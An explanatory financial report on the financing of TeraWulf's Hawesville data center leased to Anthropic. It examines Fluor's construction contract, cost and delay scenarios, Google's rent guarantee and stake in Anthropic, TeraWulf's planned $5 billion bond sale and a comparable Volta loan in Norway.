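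Lenders had become more cautious by October 2026, a year after that sale. DiMauro and Hoffman (2026) reported in *Volta’s $5 billion debt deal is a pulse check* that debt for an Anthropic-backed project in Norway came with high interest rates and a credit-rating provision. ServerNews reported that the developer Nscale was also looking for a large company, possibly Nvidia, to guarantee its borrowing for an Anthropic data center.

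## 4 November 2026: Fluor's contract to build the campus

On the day TeraWulf named Google as guarantor, it announced that Fluor would build the whole Hawesville campus. Google's support for a building starts only when rent begins on that building's last data hall, so until then lenders depend on Fluor's work and TeraWulf's money.

Fluor had been working on the project since 16 March 2026, when it signed a limited notice to proceed, which lets a contractor start on defined early tasks before agreeing on a full contract. The notice covered master planning and pre-construction services, which Fluor (2026) said it would lead from its data center office in Greenville, South Carolina. TeraWulf had no tenant at the time, and the notice let it pay for engineering without committing to several billion dollars of construction.

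The November contract expanded Fluor's work to designing all three buildings, buying the equipment and doing the construction. Fluor will hand over the halls in stages between late 2027 and the second quarter of 2028. Obando listed the contract's value as undisclosed, and Fluor also gave no figure for the March agreement, which it booked in the first quarter.

The job is large even for Fluor. The company had a backlog (signed work not yet done) of $26.9 billion at the end of June, according to YesPress' *Fluor learned to build the contract first* (2026). A $4 billion contract would equal about 15% of that, though Fluor's share of the project may be smaller if TeraWulf buys some of the equipment itself.

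In August, Fluor's chief executive, Jim Breuer, said that power projects suited the company better than the data centers they supply (Loria 2026, *Fluor targets energy over data centers*). By November he was naming data centers among the kinds of work that would keep the backlog growing. *Fluor eyes 25 potential megaprojects with average value of $4.5B* (Obando 2026) described prospects worth about $112 billion in all, four times the June backlog. If Fluor won even a quarter of that, Hawesville would have to compete with many new projects for Fluor's engineers and managers.

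### Who pays if costs run over

The pricing terms of an EPC contract decide who pays if the job costs more than planned. Suppose the two companies expect the work to cost $3.8 billion and consider $200 million a fair fee for Fluor. They could agree on any of three kinds of price:

- **Fixed price.** Fluor builds the campus for a set sum, here $4.1 billion, which includes an extra $100 million for taking the risk. It keeps any savings and pays for any overrun.
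- **Reimbursable price.** TeraWulf pays whatever the work costs, plus the $200 million fee.
- **Guaranteed maximum price.** TeraWulf pays the cost plus the fee, but only up to a ceiling, here $4.2 billion. Fluor pays for anything above it.

| Contract | TeraWulf pays if the work costs $3.6 billion | TeraWulf pays if it costs $4.3 billion | Fluor's result at $4.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed price | $4.1 billion | $4.1 billion | $200 million loss |
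| Reimbursable | $3.8 billion | $4.5 billion | $200 million profit |
| Guaranteed maximum | $3.8 billion | $4.2 billion | $100 million loss |

Lenders like a fixed or capped price because it lets them know how much money will finish the buildings. Fluor prefers reimbursable work, which made up 85% of its June backlog. For example, a Fluor subsidiary recently won $2.4 billion of naval nuclear work for its costs plus a fixed fee (Obando, 2026, *Fluor subsidiary nabs $2.4B Navy nuclear contract*). The other 15% of the backlog came to about $4 billion, so a fixed price for all of Hawesville could have roughly doubled the amount of work on which Fluor must pay for overruns.

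TeraWulf and Fluor chose a guaranteed maximum price, but in early November they were still settling the amount, so the signed contract did not yet give lenders a ceiling. Waiting lets Fluor finish more of the design, so it can estimate costs better and add less for surprises. But TeraWulf's bargaining position weakens as work proceeds, since replacing a builder halfway through would be slow and expensive. The amount also matters, because if both companies expect to spend $4.2 billion, a $5 billion ceiling protects TeraWulf only against overruns of more than $800 million.

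A ceiling also normally rises if the owner changes the design. At Lake Mariner, TeraWulf and its tenant Fluidstack were still changing the electrical and cooling systems after construction had started. TeraWulf agreed to contribute about $150 million to Fluidstack's fit-out costs and expects more than $300 million of extra rent over ten years in return (TeraWulf, 2026). If that rent arrives evenly, TeraWulf earns about 15% a year on its contribution, but it has to pay the contribution before it receives the rent. A similar change at Hawesville could leave TeraWulf needing more cash during construction.

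### What the buildings should cost

In March, Construction Dive put TeraWulf's investment at $3 billion to $4 billion, using data from Cleanview, which tracks data center projects. After the Anthropic lease, *TeraWulf-Anthropic Deal Paves Way for Kentucky Data Center Construction* (Funderburk, 2026) projected about $4 billion of construction spending. TeraWulf gave regulators its own range in August, and Moadel reported a higher range in November.

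| Date | Estimate | Per megawatt, for 401 MW of critical IT load | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | $3.0–4.0 billion | $7.5–10.0 million | TeraWulf's investment in the campus |
| July 2026 | about $4 billion | about $10.0 million | Construction spending |
| August 2026 | $3.5–4.0 billion | $8.7–10.0 million | Buildings and permanent site infrastructure, without Anthropic's computers |
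| November 2026 | $4.0–4.5 billion | $10.0–11.2 million | Development costs, without a published breakdown |

TeraWulf told Kentucky's attorney general that its August range assumed about 370 megawatts at $9.5 million to $10.0 million each, which comes to between $3.5 billion and $3.7 billion. The top of the range, $4.0 billion, would require about 400 megawatts at those prices, so it may allow for the larger campus that Anthropic leased.

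The midpoint rose by $500 million, or 13%, between August and November. The increase from 370 to 401 megawatts is only 8%, so the expected price per megawatt must have risen too. TeraWulf's November range of $10 million to $12 million per megawatt implies a total cost of up to $4.8 billion, which is above the top of Moadel's range.

A year earlier, TeraWulf had expected to pay $8 million to $10 million per megawatt at Abernathy, according to The Energy Mag's *TeraWulf Expands AI Infrastructure With $9.5 Billion Fluidstack Joint Venture* (2025). Both ends of the range have since risen by $2 million, even though Hawesville came with a working substation. The increase may reflect what TeraWulf spent on earlier projects. In its August filing, the company described $9.5 million to $10.0 million as consistent with its experience at Lake Mariner and Abernathy, which is near the top of the original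 range.

Building Hawesville at $12 million per megawatt instead of $10 million would add about $800 million to the cost. TeraWulf plans to put in only about $1 billion of its own money alongside its bonds, so a firm price cap from Fluor would be very valuable. The estimates also do not clearly include interest during construction or the roughly $300 million cost of acquiring the site, which helps explain why TeraWulf is seeking more money than the buildings should cost.

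### If the campus is six months late

Construction contracts usually handle lateness with delay damages, a daily sum the contractor owes after an agreed date. The owner does not have to prove its actual loss, but the contract normally caps the total. Performance security protects the owner if the contractor cannot finish or pay. It may be a bond from an insurer, a letter of credit from a bank or a guarantee from the contractor's parent. A parent guarantee would matter here because Fluor Enterprises, which signed the contract, is a subsidiary of Fluor Corporation.

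Neither company has disclosed what damages or security the Hawesville contract provides. Interest on $5 billion at an assumed 7% is nearly $1 million a day, so daily damages below that would not cover the interest.

Suppose Fluor's plan is to finish the three buildings in January, March and June 2028, but each is six months late. Rent for the first full year is about $730 million, so the delay would hold back about $365 million.

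| | On time | Six months late |
|---|---|---|
| Google's support starts, first building | January 2028 | July 2028 |
| Google's support starts, second building | March 2028 | September 2028 |
| Google's support starts, third building | June 2028 | December 2028 |
| Rent held back | none | $365 million |
| Interest due over the six months | $175 million | $175 million |

TeraWulf might still collect that rent eventually. 智东西 counted the lease's 20 years from delivery, so a delay would also push back the end of the lease. But rent paid in 2048 would come too late to repay bonds that fall due years earlier. Meanwhile, TeraWulf would have to pay the interest from reserves or its own cash. It would also be paying staff to look after buildings that earned nothing. Such costs came to $6.8 million at Lake Mariner in the second quarter of 2026.

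WULF Compute's bondholders have already been through a similar period. The company made its first half-yearly interest payment, about $124 million, in April 2026, two months before it delivered its first hall to Fluidstack.

If only one of the four halls in each building were six months late, TeraWulf would wait for about $91 million of rent instead of $365 million, but Google's support for all three buildings would still start six months late. Lenders are therefore better off if Fluor finishes one building at a time than if it finishes three-quarters of each.

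A long delay could mean that Google never supports the campus. If Anthropic gained the required rating on 1 February 2028, as in the earlier example, Google's support would end on 1 May, before Fluor had finished any of the late buildings. Lenders would have a better-rated tenant by then, but they would have had no backing from Google throughout construction.

### TeraWulf's record at Lake Mariner

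TeraWulf has missed some of its target dates at Lake Mariner, mostly by weeks or a few months. The first targets below come from *TeraWulf Jumps 22% on $3.7B AI Hosting Deal* and, for CB-5, from The Energy Mag's *TeraWulf, Fluidstack Expand AI Campus to 360 MW with Google’s $3.2B Backing* (2025).

| Building | Target in August 2025 | Position by early November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CB-3 | First half of 2026 | First hall delivered in late June, second in July |
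| CB-4 | End of 2026 | No rent yet; all four halls due by the end of the year |
| CB-5 | Second half of 2026 | First deliveries due in early 2027 |

CB-4 could still meet its original date, but TeraWulf has struggled to predict its progress even a couple of months ahead. In early August, technology chief Nazar Khan expected the first CB-4 hall to start earning rent in late September. It still had not by early November, although TeraWulf had only recently agreed on a new schedule with Fluidstack.

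Khan attributed the earlier schedule changes mainly to an industry-wide shortage of electricians and the design changes for Fluidstack. TeraWulf had to bring in a second electrical contractor. At Hawesville, Fluor will be responsible for finding electricians. Fluor has been in business since 1912 and has far more experience with large projects than TeraWulf, but it will be hiring in the same tight market.

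Khan described a series of checks that a hall must also pass before it counts as delivered and rent begins. They start with design and factory tests. TeraWulf then confirms that the equipment is properly installed and powers up each system, while the tenant starts bringing in its server racks. A further round of performance tests comes last. If the Hawesville lease works the same way, late chips could delay rent and Google's support even if Fluor finished on time, unless the lease treats a hall as delivered when the tenant causes the delay.

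TeraWulf has allowed more time at Hawesville than it first did at Lake Mariner, where it planned to deliver more than 360 megawatts within about 16 months of signing the first Fluidstack leases. Fluor has about 20 months from the November contract to deliver 401 megawatts at Hawesville, and it had already spent more than seven months on planning and early work. But if TeraWulf finishes CB-5 in April 2027, Lake Mariner will also have taken 20 months, so the Hawesville schedule has little room for delay unless Fluor builds faster than TeraWulf's earlier contractors did.

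## Why Google guarantees rent for a data center it does not operate

TeraWulf has explained why it wanted Google's support, but outsiders have to infer why Google gave it. The best-supported explanation is that Google sells computing to Anthropic and owns part of the company, so Google gains when Anthropic can open more data centers. Google also earns a fee, could end up with the space, and spends no cash unless Anthropic defaults. These terms make the guarantee cheaper or safer for Google, but they do not explain why Anthropic is the final user at all seven known projects that Google backs.

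### What the companies have said

TeraWulf's finance chief, Patrick Fleury, said investment-grade support had improved the project's financing terms and would help the company obtain competitive long-term debt, 金融界 reported. This explains why TeraWulf wanted a guarantor, but any company with a high credit rating could have provided the guarantee.

Anthropic also has an interest in the guarantee, because it needs computing capacity and cannot use a new building until its landlord has borrowed the money to build it. Demand for its products Claude Code and Cowork surprised the company in 2026, and it scrambled to find capacity, according to The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*.

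Alphabet does not explain in its filings why it would guarantee Anthropic's rent. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing with the filings of its business partners, and found that Alphabet did not name Anthropic in its 2026 filings, referring only to "a private company". This may be because Anthropic accounts for a small share of Alphabet's revenue. Its minimum spending with Google averages about $16.5 billion a year, or 4% of that revenue. The suppliers for which an Anthropic contract equaled 39% or more of revenue all named Anthropic.

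智东西 suggested that Google might be trying to win orders for its TPU chips, but did not attribute this explanation to Google.

### Google as a supplier

Google already sells Anthropic a great deal of computing. Anthropic committed to spend at least $114.5 billion with Google through July 2033, according to the October version of its prospectus, as reported in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026). *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) puts the minimum at $121.3 billion by early November. Anthropic must pay for the capacity even if it does not use it, but only as Google delivers it. Anthropic can end the contract only if Google seriously breaches it and fails to fix the breach.

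Google has also put money into Anthropic:

| Arrangement | Amount | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum spending with Google | $121.3 billion | Runs through July 2033; Anthropic must make up most shortfalls |
| Additional TPU capacity | $125–150 billion (estimate) | Delivery from 2028 to 2031; Google is one of the suppliers |
| Shares Google bought under a March 2026 agreement | about $10.0 billion | No voting rights |
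| Further funding from Google | up to $20 billion | Available through December 2030 if Anthropic meets certain conditions |
| Google's option to buy shares at the listing price | up to $10 billion | Any purchase reduces the further funding |

Anthropic will bring its own machines to a building it rents from TeraWulf, so Hawesville will not be part of Google's cloud. Anthropic might even use the campus for work it would otherwise have run in Google's data centers. The spending minimum protects Google from much of that risk until 2033. But Google will make new sales at Hawesville only if Anthropic fills at least some of the halls with TPUs.

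It is unclear which chips Anthropic will install at Hawesville, and the reported terms of Google's guarantee do not require TPUs. TPUs are plausible because Anthropic needs buildings for the TPU systems it is leasing, and deliveries of the additional capacity begin in 2028, the year TeraWulf plans to finish the campus. But Anthropic also uses other companies' chips. Zinner reported that Anthropic's agreements with SpaceXAI, worth up to $120.5 billion, are for Nvidia-based capacity.

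Google could earn more from TPU sales for Hawesville than from a fee for its guarantee. If Anthropic spent all of the $10 billion estimated for the site's computing equipment on TPU systems, and Google kept a hypothetical 10% as profit, Google would earn $1 billion. A guarantee fee of $50 million a year would take 20 years to bring in that much, and TeraWulf expects Google's support to end in 2028. Anthropic would probably also replace the machines at least once during a 20-year lease, since it is leasing its current TPU systems for only five years.

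### Google as a shareholder

Google agreed to provide Anthropic with up to $20 billion more if Anthropic reaches revenue targets and meets conditions under some of its computing agreements with other companies. Google can postpone the payments tied to revenue. Anthropic had drawn none of the money at the end of June 2026. It redacted the revenue targets when it published the contract, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

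The $10 billion purchase and the $20 billion of further funding total $30 billion, but Catenaa, a news site, put Alphabet's total pledge at up to $40 billion. The reason for the difference is unclear, though Alphabet's own filings support the $20 billion figure for further funding.

On 10 November, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option and TPU Use* (2026) reported that Google had not yet used its option to buy more Anthropic shares. It is unclear whether Google had done so by the time Anthropic listed on 19 November.

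The size of Google's stake in Anthropic is also unclear. Anthropic's agreement with Google limits it to 14.99%, although Google can waive the limit. Cape Fear Advisors calculated from Alphabet's accounts that the stake's book value could not have exceeded roughly $125 billion, the total for all of Alphabet's investments in private companies and about 31% of its annual revenue.

Even a much smaller stake would give Google a strong reason to help. If Google's Anthropic shares were worth $50 billion, a 1% rise in Anthropic's value would add $500 million, equal to ten years of the hypothetical $50 million fee. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* cites a Fortune report that about half of Google's and Amazon's recent AI profit gains came from raising the recorded value of their Anthropic holdings.

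Google's shares in Anthropic do not let it decide which chips Anthropic buys. They belong to a non-voting class held mainly by business partners, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A company controlled by Anthropic's founders has 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and an independent trust chooses a majority of the board. To get Anthropic to use TPUs, Google has to persuade it or make that part of a contract.

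Google's stake in Anthropic doesn't fully explain the guarantee, though, because Google takes on all the risk and shares the benefit with every other Anthropic shareholder. If Google's stake is within the limit, at least 85% of any increase in Anthropic's value goes to other people. Amazon valued its own Anthropic holdings at $238.7 billion at the end of September, nearly twice the highest value Alphabet could have recorded for Google's. Some of that gap comes from different accounting methods, but Amazon also has a great deal to gain from Anthropic's growth. Yet Google is the guarantor at all seven sites, so it probably expects a benefit that other shareholders would not get, most likely TPU sales.

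### The fee, the space and the cash

Google charges a fee for its support at Hawesville, but the fee alone is a weak explanation for the guarantee. TeraWulf can recover the fee from Anthropic, the customer Google is helping. Google owns part of Anthropic, so when the payment reduces Anthropic's profits, Google bears a little of its own fee, up to 15 cents of each dollar if its stake is within the 15% limit.

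A company that sold guarantees mainly for the fees would also want tenants other than Anthropic, partly to avoid depending on a single tenant. Anthropic is the final user of all seven known projects. Alphabet does not identify the projects behind its totals, so it may have backed others with different final users. A few such leases would make the fee a more convincing motive.

The right to take over the lease could be valuable because developers elsewhere wait years for power, but Google has no claim on the space while Anthropic pays its rent. According to Griffin, Fleury described the takeover as mandatory unless Google pays to end the lease. If Google had mainly wanted the power at Hawesville, it could have tried to lease the campus itself.

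The takeover makes more sense as a way for Google to limit its losses, by using the space itself or renting it to cloud customers. That would be easier if the halls already held TPUs. The TPUs would still belong to Anthropic or its lessor, so Google would have to buy or rent them, or bring in its own.

The explanation that Google needs to save cash has better support. Alphabet spent more on buildings and equipment in the first nine months of 2026 than its operations brought in, and it set out to raise $80 billion by selling shares, including $10 billion to Berkshire Hathaway, according to the Miami Herald's *Alphabet plans to raise $80B for AI goals, Berkshire to invest $10B*. By guaranteeing the rent, Google helps get Hawesville built with money from TeraWulf and its bondholders.

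This explains why Google offered a guarantee instead of a building, but not why it wanted to help Anthropic. The saving could also reverse, because Google would have to pay Anthropic's rent after a default, possibly during a slump that had also made it harder for Alphabet to raise money.

### One customer behind the Fluidstack leases

Fluidstack was the tenant in Google's first five known guarantees. Google appeared to be helping a small cloud company grow. Sacra's *Fluidstack becomes AI infrastructure originator* describes the Lake Mariner contracts as Fluidstack's move from short-term chip rentals to a decade of steady revenue.

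The evidence that Anthropic was the real user varies by site. Epoch AI found that all five sites were for Anthropic, and a separate report by Oladimeji named Anthropic as a user of Lake Mariner. The Energy Mag reported that TeraWulf described the Abernathy user only as a "global hyperscale AI platform developing frontier-scale foundation models". That could mean Anthropic, but it would also fit several other companies, including Google, so the claim that Anthropic was the user at Abernathy depends on Epoch AI's finding.

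If Epoch AI is right, Google has been helping to house Anthropic's computers since August 2025, and Hawesville continues that policy with Anthropic as the named tenant. The five Fluidstack sites and Hawesville together have about 1.8 gigawatts of critical IT load, and Hubbard would add more. Having several developers in several states protects Google if one building is late, but not if Anthropic cannot pay.

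The seven deals also strengthen the case that Google's main motive is its business with Anthropic, because Anthropic was the user in all of them while the developers, the tenants and Google's payment changed.

### Is Google paying for its own sales?

The main criticism is usually called circular financing. Google invests in Anthropic, sells it computing and guarantees its rent, so Google would lose on all three if Anthropic failed. Google also buys Anthropic's models and resells them to cloud customers. These ties may make it hard for outsiders to tell how much computing Anthropic would demand without Google's help.

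Google can, in effect, pay for some of its own sales. It buys Anthropic shares, Anthropic spends the money on Google's computing, and Google records revenue. If investors then value Anthropic more highly because it is growing, Google can also record a gain on the shares. The $10 billion Google paid for shares under the March agreement would cover about seven months of Anthropic's average minimum spending with Google.

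But Google's investment in Anthropic would fund at most about a quarter of Anthropic's contract with Google. Even if Anthropic drew all $20 billion of the further funding and spent the full $30 billion total with Google, it would still need $91 billion from elsewhere to meet the $121.3 billion minimum.

Suppliers also finance Anthropic in other ways. Rijo found that Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes instead of cash for chip rent. The notes normally carry 9% interest, which Anthropic adds to the debt instead of paying in cash. Broadcom is lending Anthropic the rent for Broadcom's own product, which is a much clearer case of circular financing than Google's guarantee.

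If the guarantee helps TeraWulf finance a building that Anthropic then fills with TPUs, Google will have helped create orders for its own chips, even though the guarantee gives Anthropic no money. Those orders reflect real demand only if Anthropic's customers pay enough to cover the chips and the rent.

So far, those customers have been paying. Anthropic's revenue rose 1,300% in the first half of 2026, to $16.28 billion, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). About 80% came from businesses that pay by usage. Computing and infrastructure costs fell from about twice Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2025 to 55% of revenue a year later, Zinner reported. Google's share purchases do not count as revenue, so they cannot have produced that improvement directly.

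Two things weaken this reply. First, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) points out that some of the revenue reaches Anthropic through its suppliers, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft all resell its models, though the final customers are usually outsiders. Second, Google's own use of the models is not outside demand, and it is unclear how much Google buys.

The more serious weakness is that Anthropic's customers can get out of their commitments far more easily than Anthropic can get out of its own. Many can cut their use or cancel with little or no notice. Kahn reported that at the end of June Anthropic had only about $10.8 billion of contracted sales still to deliver, or 9% of what it must spend with Google alone. Anthropic has been offering discounts to customers who accept multi-year minimums, which would narrow the gap, but it also warned investors that it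 might have to cut its prices.

Good evidence suggests that Anthropic wants the capacity for its own business rather than to please its investors. 金融界, drawing on the Financial Times, reported that Anthropic's data center costs rose from 48% of revenue in the second quarter to 58% in the third, partly because it had signed expensive short-term computing contracts to keep up with demand. A company with too many data centers would have no reason to sign such contracts. The same figures also show that real demand can be unprofitable to serve.

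Those short-term arrangements also give Anthropic some room to cut costs before it misses any rent. It expects to spend about $3.1 billion a month with SpaceXAI from December 2026, and either company can cancel on 90 days' notice once the initial terms end in January and March 2027. Canceling everything would save about $37 billion a year, roughly 50 times the estimated first full year's rent at Hawesville. Anthropic would also lose the computing, so canceling would help only if its customers needed less of it, which is the kind of slump lenders worry about.

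The last reply is that Google could use the building or find another tenant for it. This works well if Anthropic fails because customers have moved to a competitor that needs the space, but badly if customers are buying less AI altogether. The investment firm Bernstein was fairly confident that AI companies would honor their existing computing contracts but had doubts about whether some independent suppliers could renew them, according to 金融界. Bernstein was writing mainly about OpenAI, but the distinction applies here too, because a lease signed today is little guide to the rent the next tenant would pay.

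### What a default in 2029 could cost Google

A rough example shows how the three kinds of loss add up. Suppose that Anthropic goes bankrupt in the middle of 2029 without having gained the credit rating that would end Google's support, and that:

- Google has paid $20 billion for Anthropic shares, made up of the $10 billion purchase and half of the further funding, and the shares become worthless.
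- Anthropic's contract with Google has four years left at $16.5 billion a year, or $66 billion in all.
- Google takes over the Hawesville leases, on which it owes about $3.1 billion of rent over the same four years.
- Google's other guarantees for Anthropic's sites come to $40 billion by then, somewhat less than the $48.0 billion total for Alphabet's guarantees in September 2026.
- Google can use or resell all this capacity for 70% of what Anthropic had agreed to pay, so it loses 30% of each amount. After four years, prices recover.
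- Google gets nothing from the bankruptcy.

The table also shows the result if the capacity keeps its full value or falls to 40% of it.

| Google's loss | Capacity keeps its full value | Worth 70% | Worth 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic shares | $20.0 billion | $20.0 billion | $20.0 billion |
| Cloud contract | none | $19.8 billion | $39.6 billion |
| Hawesville rent | none | $0.9 billion | $1.9 billion |
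| Other guarantees | none | $12.0 billion | $24.0 billion |
| **Total** | **$20.0 billion** | **$52.7 billion** | **$85.5 billion** |

At 70%, Google would lose $52.7 billion. Alphabet could survive that loss, which is about a quarter of what it plans to spend on buildings and equipment in 2026. The example leaves out Google's earlier investments in Anthropic, any unpaid TPU orders, and the paper gains that Alphabet would have to reverse. If Alphabet had valued its stake in Anthropic at $100 billion before the default, it would write off another $80 billion, though without spending any cash.

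The critics are right that Google's losses would come at the same time. A single fall in the price of computing would reduce the value of Google's cloud capacity, Hawesville and every other building it had guaranteed, while Google was also losing its investment in the shares.

Hawesville accounts for less than 2% of the loss at 70%, so Google would have saved little by refusing to back it. A shortage of data centers, however, could hold back Anthropic, the customer on which the rest of the loss depends. That is a sensible reason to sign one more guarantee, but it would justify the next one equally well, and Google's guarantees already account for about $13 billion of the loss in this example.

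## December 2026: the $5 billion bond sale

In early December 2026, a month after announcing Google's guarantee, TeraWulf was preparing to sell about $5 billion of high-yield bonds to pay for the Hawesville campus. The Financial Times first reported the plan, citing people familiar with it. According to Faisal, Morgan Stanley will lead the sale and TeraWulf will add about $1 billion of its own money.

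On 4 December the sale was still days away, and the bonds did not yet have credit ratings or an interest rate. TeraWulf's finance chief, Patrick Fleury, said it was too early to discuss pricing but that early feedback from investors was positive. He had reason to sound positive, since TeraWulf was about to ask investors for $5 billion.

In a sale like this, the bank presents the project to large investors, collects their orders and looks for the lowest interest rate at which it can sell all the bonds. If orders are weak, the borrower can offer a higher rate, sell fewer bonds or wait. The process can be quick; The Energy Mag reported that TeraWulf expected to close its first project bond sale a week after pricing it.

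Fleury gave one clue about the price, saying that first bond yielded about 7%. TeraWulf sold it at face value with a 7.75% coupon, so its original buyers earned 7.75%. If Fleury meant its yield now, the bond has risen to roughly 2.5% above face value. That would make sense, because TeraWulf has since finished one of the three Lake Mariner buildings. Hawesville has no finished buildings, so its bonds should yield more than 7% unless investors find its lease or guarantee much more attractive than Lake Mariner's.

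### Why $5 billion

In July, TeraWulf planned to borrow about $3.5 billion. Faisal describes that sum as debt for the first phases, in which case the extra $1.5 billion would pay for the rest of the campus. But Oladimeji and 金融界's *TeraWulf(WULF.US)拟融资35亿美元建设AI数据中心 首次进军杠杆贷款市场* (2026) reported that month that the $3.5 billion was for the campus, without mentioning phases.

The $500 million rise in TeraWulf's construction estimate since August could explain a third of the extra borrowing. Even so, the $6 billion of bonds and equity is well above the latest estimates of $4.0 billion to $4.8 billion.

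TeraWulf has not published a budget, but ordinary financing costs could account for most of that gap. The estimate below assumes TeraWulf borrows $5 billion at 7% at the start of 2027 and pays interest for 18 months before the campus is fully open. The reserve and selling fees are also assumptions.

| Use of the money | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Building the campus | $4.0–4.8 billion |
| Interest until the end of June 2028 | $525 million |
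| Reserve equal to six months' interest | $175 million |
| Cash already paid for the site | $200 million |
| Fees for selling the bonds, at 1.5% | $75 million |
| **Total** | **$5.0–5.8 billion** |

That leaves between $0.2 billion and $1.0 billion for cost overruns. The margin would be larger if the construction estimates already include the site. Rent from halls that open early and interest on unspent money would also add to it. TeraWulf's $1 billion may include money it has already spent on the site.

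The bonds would finance about 83% of the $6 billion cost, compared with 95% at Hut 8's River Bend. They come to about $12.5 million per megawatt, far above the $8.7 million implied by the July plan and close to the $13.3 million at River Bend and Meridian Arc.

The type of debt seems to have changed too. In July, Fleury was talking to Morgan Stanley about combining high-yield bonds with a leveraged loan, which would have been TeraWulf's first. A leveraged loan is one that banks make to a company with a junk credit rating and then sell to investors. The December reports mention only bonds.

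That could matter in 2028. A borrower can usually repay a leveraged loan early at little cost, whereas high-yield bonds normally restrict early repayment or charge extra for it. If Anthropic gains a strong rating, TeraWulf will want to replace its debt with cheaper debt. Refinancing $5 billion at River Bend's 6.2% instead of 7.5%, for example, would save $65 million a year, but an early repayment charge would offset some of that.

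### Can the rent pay for the debt?

Anthropic's rent will average $950 million a year over 20 years, but TeraWulf has to pay running costs before it pays lenders. At the first two Fluidstack buildings, TeraWulf expected operating expenses, property taxes and insurance to take about 15% of the rent. The same share at Hawesville would leave about $808 million in an average year, but only about $620 million in the first full year, when rent is an estimated $730 million.

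The table shows how many times that income, before income tax, would cover the yearly payments on $5 billion if all three buildings are open, Anthropic pays for its own electricity and TeraWulf recovers Google's fee.

| Payment to lenders | Per year | Cover in the first full year | Cover in an average year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest only, at 7% | $350 million | 1.8 times | 2.3 times |
| Interest only, at 8% | $400 million | 1.6 times | 2.0 times |
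| Equal payments that clear the debt in 20 years, at 7% | $472 million | 1.3 times | 1.7 times |
| The same, at 8% | $509 million | 1.2 times | 1.6 times |

The first-year column is more useful for bondholders because the bonds will probably fall due long before rent reaches its 20-year average. If rent rises by about 2.7% a year, it will reach that average around the eleventh year. Both of TeraWulf's earlier project bonds ran for about five years.

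A five-year bond would leave most of the debt unpaid when it matured. If the Hawesville bonds fall due at the end of 2031 and full rent begins in mid-2028, TeraWulf would collect full rent for three and a half years before then. Even if it used every dollar left after running costs and 7% interest to repay principal, it would still owe about $3.9 billion, which it would have to refinance.

Refinancing should be manageable if Anthropic is still paying. The campus would bring in about $680 million after running costs in 2032, with 16 and a half years left on the lease. Repaying $3.9 billion in equal installments over those years would take about $404 million a year at 7% interest, or $490 million at 10%, so TeraWulf could afford a much higher rate. The greater danger is that the bonds fall due when lenders doubt Anthropic or refuse to finance data centers at all.

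### Anthropic's path to a rating

Anthropic went public on 19 November in the largest initial public offering on record, selling shares at $83 each and raising about $81 billion. The Hawesville bonds would be the first big debt deal tied to Anthropic since then, so investors will be judging its credit as well as TeraWulf's project.

The proceeds would cover the first full year's rent at Hawesville more than 100 times, but they are small compared with Anthropic's commitments, which come to more than $100 billion a year through 2030. Third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year. Another quarter of nearly 50% growth would almost bring annualized revenue up to the level of those commitments, though Anthropic has other costs as well. A rating firm has to decide how much of that growth to count on.

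TeraWulf expects Anthropic to meet the rating condition that ends Google's support in 2028. The News International, citing the Financial Times, reported that Anthropic's rating was expected "in the near term". An initial investment-grade rating could come well before the "strong" one that the agreement requires, so the two timelines may refer to different ratings.

Blackstone warned that an investment-grade rating may not follow immediately. Epoch AI found that Blackstone is one of the investors financing Anthropic's TPU systems. The warning deserves some weight because the firm would benefit if Anthropic's credit improved.

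A late rating would hurt TeraWulf more than its bondholders. The bondholders would keep Google's support for longer after the buildings opened, while TeraWulf would have to wait to refinance at a lower rate.

An investment-grade rating may not make borrowing cheap. All three major rating firms rate SpaceX investment grade, yet it will pay about 8.28% on a lease of AI chips worth up to $51.3 billion, according to *What Closed, and What Is Still Waiting* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). SpaceX also pays 15% of the cost upfront. Lenders should charge less for a building than for chips, which lose value faster, but the example suggests that a rating alone may not bring TeraWulf's costs down to River Bend's level.

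### What bondholders hold after Google leaves

Once Google's support ends, bondholders will depend on Anthropic's promise to pay rent and on the campus. If the bonds resemble those for Lake Mariner, bondholders will also have a reserve for debt payments and first claim on the rent. By then TeraWulf will have spent its $1 billion on the project, so that money will protect bondholders only to the extent that the campus is worth more than the debt.

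That is a reasonable position on the day Google's backstop ends, because Anthropic will have held a strong rating for three months, and companies with such ratings rarely default within a few years. But the bonds could have more than three years left until they mature, and AI companies' fortunes change quickly.

If Anthropic later failed, the lenders' losses would depend on how long the campus stood empty and what the next tenant paid. In the first full year, running costs would be about $110 million and interest at 7% would be $350 million. A new tenant could pay 37% less than Anthropic's first-year rent and still cover both. At 8% interest, the rent could be 30% less than Anthropic's.

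An empty campus would be harder for TeraWulf to survive. Eighteen months without a tenant would cost about $525 million in interest and, if running costs did not fall, another $165 million to run the campus. A reserve equal to six months' interest would cover a quarter of that, and TeraWulf would have to find the other $515 million or so elsewhere or default. A new tenant might also want changes to the buildings before moving in.

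### Volta's loan for a campus in Norway

Two months before the Hawesville plan became public, a start-up called Volta tried to borrow $5 billion for another Anthropic project without a guarantor like Google. Volta planned to rent a hydro-powered site in Norway from Bitdeer, a bitcoin miner, fill it with chips and sell the computing to Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *JPMorgan leads a $5B debt package for Volta's AI data centre buildout* that JPMorgan had begun sounding out lenders in August.

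The terms were expensive for Volta. *不予兜底！高盛、摩根大通拒绝承销11%高息AI芯片贷，AI融资风险谁来接？*, by 李, draws on Bloomberg and the data service PitchBook LCD and puts the total at $5.012 billion over six years. Volta would pay 6.25 to 6.50 percentage points above SOFR, the overnight benchmark, and receive 97 to 98 cents for each dollar it borrowed, giving lenders a yield of 11.21% to 11.75%.

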